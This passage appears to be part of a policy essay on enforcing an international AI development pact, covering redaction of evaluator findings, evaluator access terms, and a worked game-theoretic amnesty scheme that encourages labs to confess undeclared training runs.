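Redacting a finding about a pact would do less harm, because rivals need the verdict more than the evidence. A report that a lab first used a model on 12 December, three days into a 14-day wait, reveals almost nothing about how the model works. If the lab disputed the finding, a second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence in confidence.

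Apollo's terms at OpenAI bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. An engineer's remark is quite likely to be the first sign of a breach, and a guilty lab would be unwilling to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had refused. Under a pact, that refusal should at least trigger a full inspection.

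Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific claims made by the developer and publish the results. That format would suit a pact well. Each lab could certify every month that it had started no undeclared run above the limit, and evaluators would try to disprove the claim.

### How an alarm can produce a confession

Most alarms are false, so an alarm can be weak evidence for the monitor. It can still frighten a lab that has breached the pact, because that lab knows the alarm is correct.

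In the lone-lab example, with a penalty of 100 and future gains of 30, the lab did better to confess once its chance of discovery passed 30%, and the monitor alone provided only 10%. Suppose a poor screen catches one breach in four and inspectors confirm 90% of those. If the screen and the monitor's other work are independent, the total chance of discovery rises to just over 30%, and amnesty begins to work. The screen can therefore miss most breaches, though it still needs to be much better than chance.

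The amnesty has to become less generous after an alarm. Suppose the screen catches 80% of breaches and, for simplicity, the monitor has no other way of finding them. If a flagged lab could still confess without penalty, a guilty lab would wait to see whether it was flagged. It would keep its gain of 30 in the 20% of cases without an alarm and lose nothing in the rest, so waiting would be worth 6 on average, compared with 0 for confessing at once. If the penalty for confessing after an alarm were more than 7.5, waiting would be worse than confessing at once.

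The charge should also stay below 60, because a guilty lab that is flagged and keeps quiet expects to lose 60 when inspectors have a 90% chance of confirming the breach. An innocent lab that is flagged expects to lose only 2, from the small chance of a mistaken finding, so it has no reason to confess. The discount should end once the inspectors arrive.

Confessions would also help the screen by giving the monitor its first real examples of what a breach looks like from outside, and the amnesty could require labs to hand over the relevant records. But confessions would make the remaining alarms less reliable. If labs confessed half of all breaches before the screen could detect them, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

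Harrington and Chang warn that leniency cases can crowd out a cartel authority's own investigations, and that warning applies here too. Eight inspections a year, each as large as METR's assessment of Anthropic, would take about five full-time staff. If the monitor moved half its inspectors onto paperwork for minor confessions, the chance of discovery with the poor screen would fall from 30% to 20%. Labs with serious breaches would then go back to keeping quiet, even if many minor confessions kept arriving.
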